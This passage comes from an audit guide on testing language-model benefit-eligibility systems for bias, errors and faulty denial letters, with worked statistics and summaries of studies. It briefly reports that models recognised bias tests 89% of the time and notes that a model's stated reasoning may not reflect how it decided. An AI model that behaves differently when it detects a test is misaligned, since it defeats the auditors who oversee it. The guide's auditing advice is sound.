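An agency that rents a model through an interface often gets only a summary of its reasoning. The auditor can still change Maria's medical costs in the letter, or add an irrelevant note, and see whether the decision changes. If the interface doesn't allow edits to the reasoning, the auditor can supply a completed checklist with one altered entry and ask for a decision. The contract should state whether the agency receives the full reasoning or a summary, and how long the agency can keep it.

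With this level of access, written reasoning is best used for finding errors. If the reasoning gives Maria's income as $2,400, the auditor has good reason to check whether the model confused her with her daughter. Correct steps are weaker evidence because they do not rule out an influence that the reasoning omits, so they should not replace tests of the decision itself.

An agency that runs an open model on its own computers can also examine the model's internal activity. The auditor could take Maria's letter and a copy in which her medical costs are $240, find the part of the activity that seems to represent whether the costs are high enough, and transfer that part from the copy to the original. The decision should change to a denial. In a second pair of letters, in which Maria earns $1,700, the same transfer should not change the decision, because she qualifies on income. If both predictions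 hold across many letters not used in the search, and transferring random parts of the activity has little effect, the auditor has good evidence that the model treats the two financial routes as alternatives.

Internal tests would rarely be worth the effort for the heating grant, because running all 32 combinations takes less work and is easier to explain to a court. They make more sense when a program has too many combinations to test, or when a model keeps making an error that the auditor has not been able to explain by changing the letters and instructions. Even then, the auditor would have to repeat the work after a model update.

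## Testing for unequal treatment of applicants

A system that decides 95% of cases correctly may still make most of its mistakes about the same group of people. An auditor who looks for this should separate three questions, because each has a different test and a different remedy:

| Question | Example | Where the problem lies |
|---|---|---|
| Does an irrelevant detail change the decision? | Maria gets the grant if she signs as Mary Collins but not as María Gómez | The model |
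| Does the system misread facts more often for some groups? | It misses medical costs more often in translated letters | The model, or the software around it |
| Does a correctly applied rule exclude more of one group? | Fewer immigrants hold a disability certificate, because foreign doctors can't issue one | The rule |

Suppose 60% of applicants born in the country qualify for the heating grant, but only 45% of those born abroad do. If the system read every letter correctly and followed the formula, a better model would produce the same gap. The auditor measures this gap without the model, by running the answer key on the hand-labeled facts and comparing the results by group.

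The rule itself may still be unlawful. In the Universal Credit case, the minister lost over a rule that the software had applied correctly. Deliberately treating people differently by race or sex can violate equal protection, which was one of the grounds in the humanities grants ruling. Some discrimination laws also cover neutral rules that exclude one group much more often than another, which American lawyers call disparate impact. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that US regulators treat it as a warning sign in hiring if one group's selection rate is 80% or less of another's. In the example, the ratio is 45/60, or 75%. Whether a similar law covers a heating grant depends on the program and the jurisdiction, but the agency should know about the gap either way.

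### Building counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one application that differ only in a detail that is irrelevant under the rules. Researchers have tested employers with similar pairs for decades, by sending them matching applications under different names.

The auditor starts with letters whose facts people have already labeled by hand. Many of the letters should describe cases that are close to a limit or depend on an exception, because a small influence is most likely to change the decision in those cases. The auditor then writes a second version of each letter with a different name, dialect, language or gender, and also changes every other detail that reveals the original, such as the email address and the "Mrs." in an attached doctor's note. Someone who doesn't know the test's purpose then labels both versions to confirm that the facts relevant to eligibility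 still match.

The auditor submits each version to the system separately, several times, in the format used for real applications. The auditor then counts the pairs in which the system finds only the first version eligible and the pairs in which it finds only the second eligible.

A decision may change when a name is replaced even if the applicant's group played no part. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency department triage, therefore also replaced names with others from the same group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah, to measure the effect of a new name alone. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two names per group for a similar reason. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compared each targeted change with 20 random word substitutions of the same length in the same part of the text. If random substitutions change as many decisions as the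 names do, the model is fragile, which is worth reporting, but the test has not found bias.

The auditor should also check that the model detects the cues to an applicant's group. Gaebler and colleagues asked models to state the race and gender of invented applicants, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones. If the auditor skips this check, a finding of no effect might only mean that the model did not associate the names with any group.

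### Eighteen changes one way and six the other

Suppose the auditor tests 500 letters, each signed once with a common English name and once with a common Spanish name. The auditor runs each version several times, counts the first result as the decision, and uses the later runs to measure how stable the decisions are.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision for both names | 476 |
| Only the English name approved | 18 |
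| Only the Spanish name approved | 6 |

If names had no effect, each of the 24 changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is twice the chance of getting six or fewer heads in 24 tosses:

p = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.023

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. A p-value of 0.023 is fairly good evidence that names matter, if the auditor planned this comparison in advance. Someone who tests 20 groups can expect about one result below 0.05 even if no name has any effect, so additional comparisons need a correction. The p-value also depends on the number of letters, so 250 pairs with a split of 9 to 3 would give the same proportions but a p-value of about 0.15.

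Letters with Spanish names received 12 fewer approvals in 500, a difference of 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 4.3. This difference is the size of the effect, which the p-value does not measure. If 10,000 people with Spanish names applied with letters like those in the test, about 240 would lose an approval because of their name, though the true number could plausibly be between 50 and 430. The number would probably be lower if the auditor had deliberately chosen test letters close to the eligibility limits.

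An 80% threshold would not detect this difference. If the system approved 60% of the letters with English names, it would approve 57.6% of those with Spanish names, a ratio of 96%. The facts are identical within each of the 24 changed pairs, so one of the two decisions must be wrong, and the answer key shows which. Of the 18 pairs approved under the English name but denied under the Spanish one, some may be false denials and others may be false approvals.

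### Separating bias from instability

A model can change 24 decisions even when the letters stay the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented medical cases ten times each without altering them. Their main model gave different answers in 8.7% of comparisons between runs, and the rates for six models ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The main model's rate was lowest for whether to send a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for whether to advise caution with controlled substances (17.9%), for which the instructions gave no criteria. In the heating grant example, the changes amount to 4.8% of pairs, which is well within the range for the six models, so the evidence of bias is the uneven split of the changes, not their number.

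Bellibatlu and colleagues also show that comparing the total number of changes with the background rate can miss a real effect. Suppose a model approves a borderline letter in 50% of runs under one name and 60% under another. Two runs under the first name will differ half the time. One run under each name will also differ half the time:

- only the second name succeeds in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of pairs
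- only the first name succeeds in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of pairs

The total is 50% either way, so only the direction of the changes shows that the name matters. But if a name hurts applicants on the income route and helps those on the medical route, the two effects can cancel out, so the auditor should also count the changes separately for each route.

Repeated runs show how much a name affects a particular letter, but five runs of 100 letters do not give 500 independent pairs. If the live system decides on a single run, the auditor should not test it by majority vote, because that would make it look steadier than it is. Taking the majority of five runs removed 39% of the main model's instability.

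### Changes that alter the case

Some details are irrelevant to one program and decisive in another. Changing an applicant's gender should not affect the heating grant, but in a Medicaid file it could remove her from the category for pregnant women, and the new decision would be correct.

A change can also make the text implausible. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) created male and female versions of care records but left out those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, such as a history of mastectomy. Changing the pronouns in those records would not have described a comparable situation. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 of its cases unpaired. Exclusions make the comparison cleaner, but the test doesn't measure how the model treats the people in the excluded files, so the auditor should report how many files were left out.

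Dialect and language are harder to change than names without altering the facts in an application. A translator may turn "disability certificate" into "doctor's note", which the grant does not accept. In African American English, "I be working weekends" means that the speaker regularly works weekends, which differs from "I'm working this weekend". Someone fluent in both dialects or languages has to check that the two versions state the same facts.

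Assigning names to applications carelessly can also create a gap that looks like bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a study of hiring, lending and emergency care, reports in one part an apparent gap of 0.32 against applicants with Black names. The gap shrank to 0.01 when the study compared names on the same applications, because the Black names had been on weaker applications.

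### What tests with names have found

Gaebler and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. They then had eight models rate the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates moderately higher than White ones. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that training intended to correct bias may have caused these differences, but they did not test this.

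Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models rated Black names slightly higher, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after the correction. When models ranked several applicants together, being listed first mattered about as much as any demographic difference, or more.

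The models also tended to recognize the test. When they saw nearly identical applications side by side, they described the exercise as a check for bias 89% of the time, even when only a hobby differed. An auditor of a benefits system should therefore submit letters one at a time, mixed with ordinary ones, as the live system would receive them.

A model can pass a test for unequal treatment based on names and still treat people differently because of how they write or where they have worked. An agency could pass the test just by deleting every name before the model reads the letters. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and models could still infer race and gender accurately from the remaining text.

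### Comparing errors on real letters

To find out how the system copes with the letters people actually send, the auditor compares two rates by group. One is recall for each attribute, scored against hand labels as before. The other is the share of eligible applicants whom the system denies. Suppose the agency uses software to translate letters into English before the model reads them:

| | Written in English | Translated |
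|---|---|---|
| Letters that give medical costs | 200 | 200 |
| Amount read correctly | 188 (94%) | 170 (85%) |
| Eligible applicants | 150 | 150 |
| False denials | 6 (4%) | 15 (10%) |

The rate of false denials has to be calculated over eligible applicants only. If few people in a group qualify, false denials will be a small share of all the group's letters, even if the model wrongly denies many of those who do.

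The two groups contain different people with different letters, so comparing them is less precise than comparing pairs. The gap of 6 percentage points in false denials has a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 12 points. Even to get this precision, the auditor would usually have to sample extra translated letters, as for rare attributes.

The people who label a translated letter should work from the original. If they read only the translation, their labels will also omit any fact that the translation software dropped, and the system will seem to have made no mistake.

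The gap alone does not identify the cause, because applicants who write in another language may also have more complicated finances or send worse scans. The auditor can investigate with a swap test, replacing the software's translation with a careful human one and running the letter again. If the model now finds the medical costs, the translation caused the error. For a poorly written letter, someone can correct only the spelling and punctuation to make a counterfactual pair with the same facts.

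Agencies often don't know an applicant's race, but they usually know the applicant's age, the language of the letter and whether it was handwritten. They can start by testing for unequal treatment by those characteristics.

### Facts that summaries leave out

Some systems summarize a long file before anyone extracts facts from it, and a summary can omit different facts for different people. Rickman tested this with 617 pairs of records about older people in the care of a London local authority. Each pair described the same needs, once for a man and once for a woman. Four models wrote 29,616 summaries at six lengths.

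Llama 3, from Meta, showed no significant differences by gender. Google's Gemma used roughly 5% more words about physical health for men than for women and roughly 8% more about mental health. It described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Rickman searched for diagnoses the models might have invented and found only 18, so the differences came mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

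The study did not measure whether anyone received less care as a result. But if a rule depends on a named condition, a summary that replaces the condition's name with "complications" removes evidence that later steps cannot recover. Llama 3 and Gemma were both small models from 2024. Rickman first used Llama 3 to correct spelling and punctuation in all the records, so the study did not test how the models handle badly written notes.

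### How a person writes

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether models respond to cues in a person's writing. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots and placed each one before a series of new questions. One hundred of the questions concerned 50 US government benefits, with one eligible and one ineligible applicant for each. Each question contained all the relevant facts, so the earlier conversation should not have affected the answer.

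In Kearney and colleagues' study, the two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men. The average effect seems to have been small, but they report it only as log odds on a chart. A change of 0.05 on that scale would lower a 50% chance of a favorable answer to just under 49%. They also measured the model's probability of answering yes, which can shift without changing the answer.

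These were not counterfactual pairs, because the participants wrote about different subjects and some may have stated their gender outright. Style may therefore not be the only cause of the effect. The finding is still relevant to any agency whose chatbot talks with people before assessing them. The auditor can place Maria's facts after several different conversations and compare the answers. If the answers vary, the agency can have the model assess the facts in a separate call without the earlier conversation.

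### Housing predictions from outreach notes

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) came to a more reassuring conclusion in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*. They used records that a nonprofit's outreach workers had collected on 471 homeless people to predict the best housing each person would reach, from none to permanent supportive housing. They then tested whether adding a summary of the workers' notes made the predictions less fair.

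For each outcome, they calculated how often the model recognized the people who reached it, and how far the rate for each race or gender was from the overall rate:

| Model | Accuracy without / with notes | Average gap without / with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B, no training on the task | 33% / 47% | 2.8 / 4.4 points |
| Llama 70B, no training on the task | 23% / 31% | 1.2 / 3.9 points |
| Llama 70B, trained on the task | 70% / 69% | 7.1 / 2.1 points |

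Lee and colleagues judge that the untrained models added no bias from the text beyond what ordinary predictions from structured data already contain. The average gaps were smaller than the 7.1 points of a conventional statistical model that used no notes. But when the researchers added the notes, the gap grew in both untrained models and shrank only in the trained model, which weakens the finding.

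All of these gaps are uncertain. The researchers set aside 15% of the clients for testing, or about 71 people. With four men for every woman, that would include about 14 women, spread over four outcomes. The notes were also short and heavily redacted, which may have removed the cues that a model would react to.

The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched what had happened. Discrimination may have affected where people could live, so a model could score well by predicting the effects of that discrimination. An eligibility audit avoids this problem if it uses the law to determine the correct answers.

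### Amsterdam's welfare risk score

Amsterdam built Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. It was not a language model, but the city audited it for fairness more thoroughly than most. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the tool learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and previous benefits. The city excluded gender, nationality and age.

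The first version was still biased, though how much and against whom depended on the measure. These figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
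| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the tool treated Dutch applicants worse. A larger share of the non-Dutch applications in these data had warranted investigation, and when groups differ like this, an imperfect model generally can't equalize all four measures. The city chose to equalize the share of applicants wrongly flagged, so that the groups would share the burden of needless investigations equally.

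The city gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap by nationality nearly disappeared. In 2023, it ran the tool on almost 1,600 live applications. The tool now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the pilot that November.

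Lighthouse Reports also found that full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, were more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged even before the city corrected for nationality, and that the correction widened the gap. An agency that fixes a difference between two groups therefore has to rerun the comparison for all the others.

The city had also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, so ending the pilot meant returning to a process that was also biased. Unless an agency compares a new system with its existing process, it can't tell whether the system makes treatment more or less equal. The published record may not settle the question either. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch algorithm register, last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as out of use but still includes the claim that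 it treats most groups more equally than staff do.

The conflict between fairness measures is less severe for a rule like the heating grant's. A risk score predicts who made a mistake, and some predictions will be wrong. A system with all the facts and an exact rule can in principle decide every case correctly, leaving no false denials in any group. Approval rates could still differ between groups, but only because of the rule.

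### Why the results differ

Some of these studies found that models favored women, some found that they disadvantaged women, and some found no clear effect. One reason is that some tasks left more room for bias than others. A vague preference can easily move a teacher's rating from 3 to 4, but it is less likely to affect a decision about whether $1,950 is more than $1,800. By this reasoning, an agency should look hardest at criteria that require judgment, such as medical frailty.

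The cues also differed, since a name is a weaker signal than a whole conversation or a page of care notes. The models differed as well, and Gemma and Llama 3 gave different results on the same records although both came out in 2024. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which the direction of bias reversed between older and newer models. They point out that comparing studies that differ in models, materials, cues and measures at once cannot isolate the effect of any one.

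An auditor can isolate these effects within a single system by changing one thing at a time. If the decision on Maria's letter changes with her name, the auditor compares the facts the model extracted from each version. If one set omits her medical costs, the name affected how the model read the letter. If the two sets are the same, the name probably affected how the model combined the facts, and a rule engine that never receives the name would prevent that.

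## Checking the reasons given to applicants

Maria can contest only the reasons in the letter she gets, because she never sees the facts the system extracted or the formula it applied. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the Idaho care budgets case, the court granted an injunction because the letters explained too little.

An auditor who has checked a decision still has to check the letter explaining it, because a correct decision can come with a wrong reason. Suppose Maria had $12,000 saved, so the agency was right to deny her, but the letter gave a missing disability certificate as the reason. She would send another copy of the certificate, wait, and get a second denial, this time for her savings. Both decisions match the answer key, so counting correct decisions would not reveal the wrong reason in the first letter.

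Approvals can have wrong reasons too, and the harm comes later. If the agency approved Maria because it had recorded her age as 72, correcting the age a year later could end her grant, even though her certificate would have qualified her all along.

Checking the model's written reasoning does not replace checking the letter to the applicant. The reasoning may not reflect how the model decided, and a separate program or a second model may write the letter.

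### What a US notice must contain

The Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US agency rules, contains the federal rules for benefits letters. For SNAP, *Notice of adverse action* covers letters that reduce or end a household's benefits, and a separate rule covers denials of new applications. For Medicaid, *Content of notice* lists what a letter must include.

| Element | SNAP reductions and terminations | Medicaid |
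|---|---|---|
| Action | The proposed action | The action and the date it takes effect |
| Facts used | Not listed separately, but part of the reason | Not listed separately, but part of the "specific reasons" |
| Rule relied on | Not required | The specific regulations, or the change in law |
| Route of appeal | The right to a hearing, a phone number, whether benefits continue meanwhile, what the household may have to repay, and any free legal help | The right to a hearing and when coverage continues meanwhile |

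Neither rule lists the facts as a separate item, but a reason without facts is hard to contest. Maria cannot tell from "Your income is too high" whether the agency used her income or her daughter's. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *NOAA for Termination Model Notice*, a sample letter for states, supports including the facts, because an annotation in it gives the change in the household's situation as an example of a reason.

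States can add requirements to the federal rule. Montana DPHHS's *Notice of Adverse Action*, part of the state's SNAP manual, also requires notices to cite the specific state and federal regulations behind the action. An auditor who checked only against the federal rule would pass a Montana letter that lacked these citations.

Medicaid uses a standard income calculation to decide eligibility for most children, pregnant women and parents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of agency's decision concerning eligibility, benefits, or services* requires a letter about a decision on that income standard to also tell the person about other ways to qualify. It also requires letters to be in plain language and accessible to people with limited English or a disability. A language model may be good at simplifying a letter, but the auditor should check that it hasn't left out a condition.

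A SNAP household normally gets at least 10 days' notice before the state cuts its benefits. The state can skip this advance notice if the household signed a document reporting the change in its circumstances and the state can decide from that document alone. A model would read a letter under these conditions. If it misread one, the household could learn of the mistake on the day the benefit should have arrived, although it would still have the right to a hearing.

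Sometimes the state doesn't have to send an individual letter, for example when it has reliable information that everyone in the household has died or that the household has moved away. An auditor who samples only letters will miss these cases, so some of the sample should come from closed files without a letter.

### Four checks on each letter

Once the auditor has confirmed that the required elements are there, the next step is to test whether they are true and whether they justify the outcome:

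| Check | What the auditor compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the stated fact match the file? | The letter and the application | The letter gives Maria's income as $2,400 |
| Does the cited rule exist, and was it in force? | The citation and the dated sources in the answer key | The letter applies an income limit that starts next winter |
| Does the rule, with that fact, produce the outcome? | The letter's facts and the formula | The letter denies Maria because she is 62, although she has a certificate |
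| Does the letter leave out a route to eligibility? | The letter and every route in the rules | The letter never mentions medical costs |

For the first check, the auditor should also compare the letter with the facts the system used. Suppose the model extracted $2,400 as Maria's income and the rule engine used that figure, but a second model wrote the letter from her application and correctly gave $1,950. The letter matches the file but hides the error, so Maria has no way to learn that the agency counted her daughter's wages.

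Software can do most of the second check by looking up each citation in a table of provisions and their dates. A person still has to confirm that the provision is about the right subject, since a model can cite a real regulation that has nothing to do with the case.

The third check needs care, because a true fact and a genuine rule can still fall short of a reason for denial. In the heating grant, only three combinations of facts are enough to deny someone:

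- the applicant is under 65 and has no disability certificate
- income is over $1,800 and medical costs are $300 or less
- income is over $1,800 and savings are above $10,000

These three combinations are the only ways to fail one of the formula's two brackets, so every valid denial letter has to contain at least one of them. If more than one applies, the letter should give them all, or the applicant may fix one problem and then discover another.

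### A denial letter that cites only income

Suppose Maria, with her actual $4,000 in savings, receives this letter: "We have denied your application. Your monthly income of $1,950 is above the limit of $1,800 in section 4(a)." The letter also gives the date of the decision and explains how to appeal.

The letter has all four elements and passes the first two checks. Maria does earn $1,950, and section 4(a) sets the income limit and was in force when she applied. The letter fails the third check because section 4(a) establishes only that she can't qualify through income. With income over the limit, the other four criteria can still combine in 16 ways, and an applicant qualifies in three of them, including Maria's.

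The fourth check shows that the letter omits section 4(b), which lets people qualify through medical costs. Everything in the letter about Maria is true, so she has no reason to appeal unless she already knows the rules.

No accurate rewrite could justify this denial, because none of the three combinations applies to Maria. An agency can catch such wrong denials before they go out by having the software that assembles the letter send the case to a caseworker whenever it can't find a complete reason in the recorded facts. This catches composition errors like the one here, but not extraction errors. If the model had missed Maria's medicines and recorded her costs as zero, the letter would give a complete but false reason, and only the first check would expose it.

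### The CalFresh study

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built software that does part of this work for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They used 50 published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The original case files were not available, so they reconstructed each case from the hearing decision.

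OpenAI's o1 model translated each provision of the state's CalFresh manual into a logical rule and kept the provision's citation. It then translated the agency's explanation into the same form, using a shared list of terms so that "gross income" meant the same thing in both. A solver checked whether the law, the facts, the explanation and the outcome could all be true together. If they couldn't, the solver listed a small set of conflicting rules and the provisions they came from.

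In one case, a man in San Diego who lived alone earned $728.11 a month from a part-time job at Target and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The county ended his benefits because his gross income, $2,678.41, was over the $2,082 limit. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified section 63-409.111, which sets the income limit.

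They did the same with all 50 cases, which gave 50 original versions and 50 reversed ones:

| Category | Accuracy in telling sound from contradictory | F1 for naming the right provision |
|---|---|---|
| Student status | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Income | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Residency | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Resources | 1.00 | 0.72 |

The reported overall accuracy is 0.977, although the five categories average 0.98. The scores for naming the provision are much lower. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla write that the solver's list consistently included the expected provision, so the low scores probably come from extra provisions on the list. If the right one was always there, an F1 of 0.51 would mean about two of every three provisions named were wrong. A reviewer could still use such a list to decide where to look, but an agency couldn't copy it into a letter to an applicant. The researchers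 also point out that a contradiction can have more than one minimal set of conflicting rules, so the solver doesn't identify one particular law as the one violated.

### Why the reversed cases were easy

The main weakness of the study is how it produced the bad cases. A caseworker would immediately spot the error in a letter that approves someone because her income is too high. The solver can also catch it with little reference to the law, because the translated explanation already includes the rule that income over the limit makes a person ineligible, so adding "eligible" contradicts the explanation.

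Real faulty letters are more like Maria's, where the reason given only partly supports the outcome. The study's method could easily pass her letter. An income of $1,950 is compatible with a denial under the heating grant's rules, since 13 of the 16 remaining combinations end in denial. Unless the solver was also given her medical costs and savings, it would find no contradiction, even though Maria qualifies.

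The rule in the San Diego example has a similar gap. As printed, it makes anyone with gross income above the limit ineligible, but the hearing decision reproduced in the paper makes an exception for households with an elderly or disabled member. The man in San Diego was neither elderly nor disabled, so the result was right for him. A 62-year-old with a disability could receive the same letter, and it would pass a check against this version of the rule.

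The check also didn't cover the man's complaint. He said he had been told that his unemployment benefits wouldn't count, and he didn't dispute the amounts. Whether the benefits count depends on a different provision, and the solver received the total as an input.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla treated all 50 original explanations as sound, although the people who received them had appealed, and they did not report how many the hearing judges overturned. They acknowledge that controlled cases based on one provision don't capture the complexity of real decisions. A harder test would use hearings in which the judge rejected the agency's reason. An auditor can also create realistic faults in sound letters by changing an amount, citing last year's rule or removing a fact. The auditor can then count how many of the altered letters the software catches and how many sound letters it wrongly flags.

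The reversal could become a useful check with two changes. The auditor gives the solver the complete rules and the facts stated in the letter, leaves out the agency's claim about what those facts mean, and adds "eligible". If the solver finds a contradiction, the stated facts rule out eligibility and the reason is complete. If it finds none, as would happen with Maria's letter, someone with those facts could still qualify, so the letter doesn't justify the denial.

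### The European rulings on explanation

In the European Union, people can also demand an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted both provisions in cases about credit scores.

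The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. SCHUFA produces the score and a bank decides on the loan, so it was unclear whether the score itself was an automated decision. According to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the score counts as an automated decision if the bank gives it a determining role. The GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, but national law can make exceptions, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether a valid exception existed.

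By the same reasoning, these rules may still apply to a benefits agency even if a caseworker signs each decision. If caseworkers nearly always follow the model's recommendation, the recommendation could count as the decision. The ruling was about credit, so extending it to benefits is an inference. A high rate of agreement could also mean that the recommendations are usually right, so the auditor should find out whether caseworkers have the time and documents they would need to disagree.

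The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the assessment's logic, and another court then had to determine what the company must provide. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

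An explanation that sounds reasonable but doesn't reflect how the system reached its decision would not seem to meet the "actually applied" standard. An agency that uses a rule engine can take the explanation from the engine's log, but an agency that lets a language model decide may not know what procedure the model applied.

Telling people what would have changed the result is easier to test. Under the formula, the version of Maria with $12,000 in savings would qualify if her savings were $10,000 or less, or if her income were $1,800 or less, and a good letter would include both. The auditor then makes each change in her application and runs it through the live system. If the system still denies her with $9,000 in savings, the letter describes the law correctly but not the system, which probably treats her income as disqualifying by itself.

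Idaho called its budget formula a trade secret. In the EU, a company that makes this claim about its method must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

### Public benefits under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes beyond requiring explanations and regulates the systems themselves. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

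The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, but not those that profile people. A vendor whose model only extracts facts from letters might claim this exemption. The tests of extraction show why an agency should be cautious about this claim, since one misread figure can decide the case.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market or in use before then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. This exemption also covers later copies of the same unchanged product, so an agency could install one in 2029 and still have until August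 2030. If a vendor replaces the language model inside the product, the agency should find out whether that counts as a significant change, because it would then lose the later deadline.

The EU AI Act's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* also lets people ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies when someone bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, so it can cover cases where the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply because a caseworker makes a real decision. The agency would then have to explain in Maria's letter why it denied her and that a model had read her application.

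The start date of this right is less clear. The July regulation did not postpone it, so on paper it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a court could decide that the right has no effect before then. An agency would be safer preparing explanations now, particularly as the GDPR already requires them for automated decisions.

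## Measuring errors on real cases before and after launch

The tests described so far can show that a system makes a certain mistake, but not how many applicants it affects. Auditors choose difficult test cases, so incomes at the limit and exceptions to exceptions are far more common in a test set than in the agency's mail. A system that fails 10% of the test cases might get only 1% of real decisions wrong, or it might get 15% wrong if many real letters have a problem that nobody thought to test. To estimate the error rate on real cases, the auditor needs a random sample of real decisions and the correct answer for each.

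### Drawing the sample

Before launch, the agency can run the system on past applications, and then on new ones while caseworkers decide as usual without seeing its output. Nobody loses a grant if the system is wrong, and the auditor can compare its decisions with those staff make on the same letters in the same weeks. After launch, the auditor samples the decisions the agency has issued.

The federal rule for checking SNAP cases, *§ 275.11 Sampling* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), is a good guide to drawing a sample. It describes a method that USDA generally recommends because it is easy to run. The state lists all the cases, picks a random starting point and takes every *k*th case after it. With 10,000 heating grant decisions and time to review 500, the auditor would pick a random number from 1 to 20, then take the decision at that position and every 20th one after it.

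Under the same rule, the reviewer can't replace a missing file with one that is easier to find, because the missing files may be the ones where something went wrong. Suppose 40 of the 500 files are missing and the auditor finds 10 wrong decisions in the other 460. The error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2%, if all the missing decisions were right, to 10%, if they were all wrong. The auditor should report that range and keep looking for the files.

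For each sampled decision, people who know the program establish the facts and apply the answer key, again without seeing the system's result first.

### Why denials need their own sample

Most programs approve more applications than they deny, and a single error rate can hide what happens to the people they turn away. Suppose the 10,000 decisions break down like this:

| | Decisions | Wrong | Share wrong |
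|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| Denials | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| All | 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% |

The agency has wrongly refused 200 people, even though its overall error rate is only 2.8%. A random sample of 500 decisions would contain only about 100 denials. If 10 of those denials were wrong, the true error rate among denials could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

The auditor therefore draws separate samples, say 400 approvals and 400 denials. If 4 of the approvals and 40 of the denials are wrong, simply adding them up gives 44 errors in 800 cases, or 5.5%. That figure is too high for the program as a whole, because denials make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the decisions. Weighting each rate by its share of the decisions gives the right answer:

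0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Each percentage in the report also needs a stated denominator. The 200 people are 10% of those the agency denied, but about 2.5% of the 8,120 eligible applicants. Both figures are correct, and a vendor is likely to prefer the smaller one.

### How many cases to review

The sample size formula used earlier for extraction also works here. For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point:

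n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

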